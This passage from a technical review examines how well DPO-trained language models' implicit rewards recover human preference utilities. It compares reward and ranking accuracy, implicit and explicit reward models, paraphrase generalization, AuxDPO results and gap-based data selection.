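Wills and colleagues call reward accuracy "contextual preference accuracy". They point out that it measures whether training shifted the odds towards the preferred response, which can happen even if both responses became less probable.

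Neither score tests the size of a difference. Wills and colleagues prove that a predictor reaches the highest possible reward accuracy exactly when its sign is right on every pair that doesn't split evenly. Suppose that the true difference is 1 for every held-out pair, and that three policies all favour the better response, but by different amounts:

| Implicit reward difference | Reward accuracy | Average held-out loss |
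|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.609 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.582 |
| 5 | 73% | 1.351 |

The loss distinguishes the three policies, but accuracy doesn't. No model could score above 73% here, because annotators preferred the worse response in the other 27% of comparisons. An accuracy of 73% can therefore be the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another, depending on how consistently the annotators chose. Ranking accuracy is an even worse guide to utility because it also depends on the reference policy.

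### Why ranking accuracy is low

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which they considered more important in practice because a model's answers are samples from the policy. They took up to 1,000 pairs from each of several preference datasets and tested released models such as Zephyr 7B DPO, Tulu 2 7B DPO and Llama 2 7B Chat. Most scored below 60%. (On UltraFeedback, a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, which a random guess does about 4% of the time.)

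On AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing. Dividing each log-probability by response length raised the scores to 53% or 54%, so much of the shortfall seems to come from people choosing longer responses.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of an ideal policy by putting the share of raters who preferred each response into the formula for the policy odds. The median ideal accuracy over a range of β values was 93% to 99% without the length correction. They call the difference between actual and ideal accuracy the alignment gap, and put it at 19 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether they corrected for length.

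The alignment gap probably overstates how far training falls short. If all the raters of a pair agree, the formula implies an infinite utility difference, so Chen and colleagues replaced 100% agreement with a slightly lower figure. But small panels often agree by chance. With a true difference of 1, four raters would all choose the better response 29% of the time. The ideal policy is also fitted to the pairs it is scored on, whereas the released models may never have trained on them.

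A second experiment avoids the last problem. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run, which they show in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked incorrectly.

They explain this with a short theorem. If the reference policy's log-odds favour the rejected response by c, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 46.7, which is one standard deviation in the dataset that Yang and colleagues examined, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.009. That loss corresponds to an implicit reward difference of 4.67, which means the better response wins 99% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

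If the true difference is much smaller, a policy may leave the wrong order in place and still recover utility exactly. Suppose the reference log-odds are normally distributed around zero with that standard deviation. A policy that recovered every true difference perfectly would correct only 8.5% of the wrongly ordered pairs if every difference were 0.5, and 17% if every difference were 1. The standard deviation comes from a different dataset and model, so these figures aren't estimates for the Pythia run, but they show that results like those of Chen and colleagues are compatible with recovering utility perfectly.

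They also weakened the reference policy's influence by multiplying its log-odds in the loss by a factor γ. A lower γ makes wrong orders easier to correct, but differences in the usual implicit reward then equal the utility differences minus (1 − γ)β times the reference log-odds. During DPO training, the policy's ranking accuracy and the win rate of its generated answers rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

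### Implicit against explicit reward models

Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalize to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two by reward accuracy in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B both with DPO and as explicit reward models on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena conversations or UltraFeedback, using three random seeds for each combination. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

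On familiar data the two types were about equal, and the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets it won more than 90%. Averaging the nine combinations of model and training set gives:

| Test data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

Implicit and explicit reward models both lost more than ten points when the dataset changed, so distance from the training data matters more than the choice between them. Lin and colleagues report a deficit of at most 7% for implicit rewards. When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward was 3.6 points better than the explicit model on HH-RLHF but 2 points worse elsewhere.

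Other datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 models wrote new responses and GPT-4 judged them. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

The difference also appeared in training. In each of two rounds, Gemma-2B generated eight answers per prompt and was trained on the best and worst of them. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the answers were ranked with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% when they were ranked with the implicit reward.

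### Why paraphrases cause trouble

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model, use the same data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model applies a linear function to its internal representation of the finished response, while the implicit model uses the probabilities of the individual tokens.

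Suppose training compares "Yes" with "No" as one-word answers, and the test compares "Sure" with "Nope". If the representations are fixed, each DPO step raises the output score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves the scores of the other two words unchanged. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change only by a common factor, so the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on such unseen words stays at exactly 50% throughout training. As with other uncompared responses, the labels never link the new words to the old ones. An explicit reward model can do better because it can use similarity in meaning, since the representation of "Sure" probably resembles that of "Yes".

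For longer responses, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. Training on a chosen response raises the implicit reward of other responses that use the same tokens in similar contexts. But tokens that could replace each other compete for probability, so raising the probability of one token can lower that of its synonym.

To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate, which means the implicit reward difference had the wrong sign for nearly every pair. Training on so few distinct responses is close to a worst case, and the effect was smaller on ordinary datasets.

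They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. For the chat models, the rewording test used paraphrases and translations of the test responses, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, the rewording test used a different set of mathematics problems, and the new subjects were chat and code.

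| Training data | Test | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Rewording | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | Rewording | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The third row is the best evidence against a general weakness of implicit rewards, but it conflicts with an earlier result. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. Their Arena-trained models showed the opposite, with 73.6% for the implicit reward and 62.0% for the explicit model. Results also differ on familiar data. The explicit model's lead on UltraFeedback was more than 10 points for Razin and colleagues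 but at most 2.7 for Lin and colleagues, who tuned each method's settings separately. A clear mechanism explains the implicit reward's disadvantage under rewording, but which type does better on a new subject seems to depend on the model and the training data.

On the 2026 benchmark RMGAP, Tulu 3's implicit reward scored well below a dedicated reward model. The two models had different training data, so this result doesn't settle the question.

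Razin and colleagues also report the average size of the reward difference between two responses, which was larger for explicit models in every row of the table. But they divided it by the standard deviation of all rewards in the test set, which removes the scale needed to test equality. That standard deviation also includes variation between prompts, which pairwise choices don't determine. A model could therefore have a small normalized difference because its prompt constants vary a lot, even if every difference between responses was exactly right.

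### AuxDPO's test scores

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, their method for policies that can't express the utility, on two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has chosen and rejected responses to about 1,870 prompts. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 exam questions with up to ten answers each. They turned these questions into preference pairs by treating the correct answer as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model after training on UltraFeedback.

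| Model | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | +32.4 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1 | +43.3 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2 | +18.4 | +11.3 | +22.2 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every test, though IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro. AuxDPO's lead over DPO on RewardBench 2 shrank to about 10 points when the training pairs came from that benchmark.

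These scores compare the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, so they measure ranking accuracy. They can't be reward accuracies, because the starting model is its own reference and gives every response an implicit reward of zero. The results are good evidence that AuxDPO makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They provide little evidence about utility recovery, because AuxDPO by design moves part of the utility out of the policy and into its auxiliary numbers.

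Gopalan and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B generate answers to MMLU-Pro. The starting model got 25.4% right, the model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback got 27.1%, and the one trained with AuxDPO got 39.3%. This test, too, measures the policy. Exam answers are also either right or wrong, so the labels contain no degrees of preference for a model to recover.

### What data selection needs

Some practical uses of the implicit reward need less than equality:

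| Use | What the implicit reward must get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best and worst of several answers | The order of responses to one prompt |
| Keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap | The order of gaps, across prompts |
| Keeping pairs whose gap is below a fixed utility difference | The size of gaps near that threshold |
| Predicting how often people will choose a response | The size of every gap |

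Qi and colleagues train on the tenth of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, so they mostly need the gaps to be in the right order across pairs. Multiplying every gap by ten would select the same pairs. Accuracy scores don't test this order, because they only check whether the preferred response in each pair gets the higher reward. For example, if two pairs have true utility differences of 0.3 and 2, implicit reward gaps of 3 and 1 would give perfect accuracy but select the wrong pair.

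The argument for selecting pairs with small gaps is that DPO gives a pair's gradient more weight when its implicit reward difference is smaller. However, the gaps come from an already trained Llama 3 model, and the selected data train a different model. At the start of DPO, the new model's implicit reward differences are all zero, so every pair gets the same weight. The argument works only if the Llama 3 model's gaps predict which pairs will have small differences in the new model later in training.

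When Qi and colleagues trained policies, the selected tenth of the data beat the full dataset on seven of eight scores. The comparison with a random tenth is more informative because it holds the amount of data fixed. The selected tenth's length-adjusted win rates were 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points higher than the random tenth's on all four datasets. When they trained reward models, the selected tenth beat the full dataset on 11 of 20 scores but lost on reasoning every time, scoring 61% against 84% on one dataset. Across policies and reward models, it beat the full dataset on 64% of scores, slightly below the 67.5% they quote. The implicit reward gap therefore seems to contain useful information about difficulty, but a modest gain in training doesn't show whether the gaps are the right size.

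### Where accuracy bears on the theory

Held-out accuracy supports one distinctive prediction of the theory, that a policy's implicit reward can judge answers well even when the policy can't generate good ones. Some researchers had suggested that implicit rewards generalize poorly because the model must learn to generate correct answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, Pythia-1B's implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, but the policy generated no correct routes.

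A policy's implicit reward can favor correct routes even when the policy almost never produces them. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward advantage of 1 means that the odds of a correct route over an incorrect one are about 22,000 times higher than under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives correct routes a total probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the trained policy still almost never produces one.

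The poor results on paraphrases don't contradict the theory either. The proof covers only responses connected by comparisons, and how a new response ranks depends on how the network generalizes. The results do show that an implicit reward can fit its training pairs and still fail to measure the utility of paraphrased answers.

The same held-out pairs could also partly test whether the implicit reward differences are the right size. The test would group pairs by implicit reward difference and count how often people chose the response with the higher implicit reward. If the differences are on the Bradley-Terry scale, people should choose that response in about 88% of pairs with a difference of 2. One label per pair is enough because the test pools pairs, and 1,000 pairs with a difference near 2 would be enough to estimate that frequency to within about one percentage point. A policy whose differences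 were all ten times too large would clearly fail this test, although its accuracy would be unchanged.

Passing the test would still not prove equality for each pair. A group in which half the true differences were 1.4 and half were 3.1 would also produce a win rate of 88%. The test would also not reveal a bias towards long answers, since the held-out labels share it.
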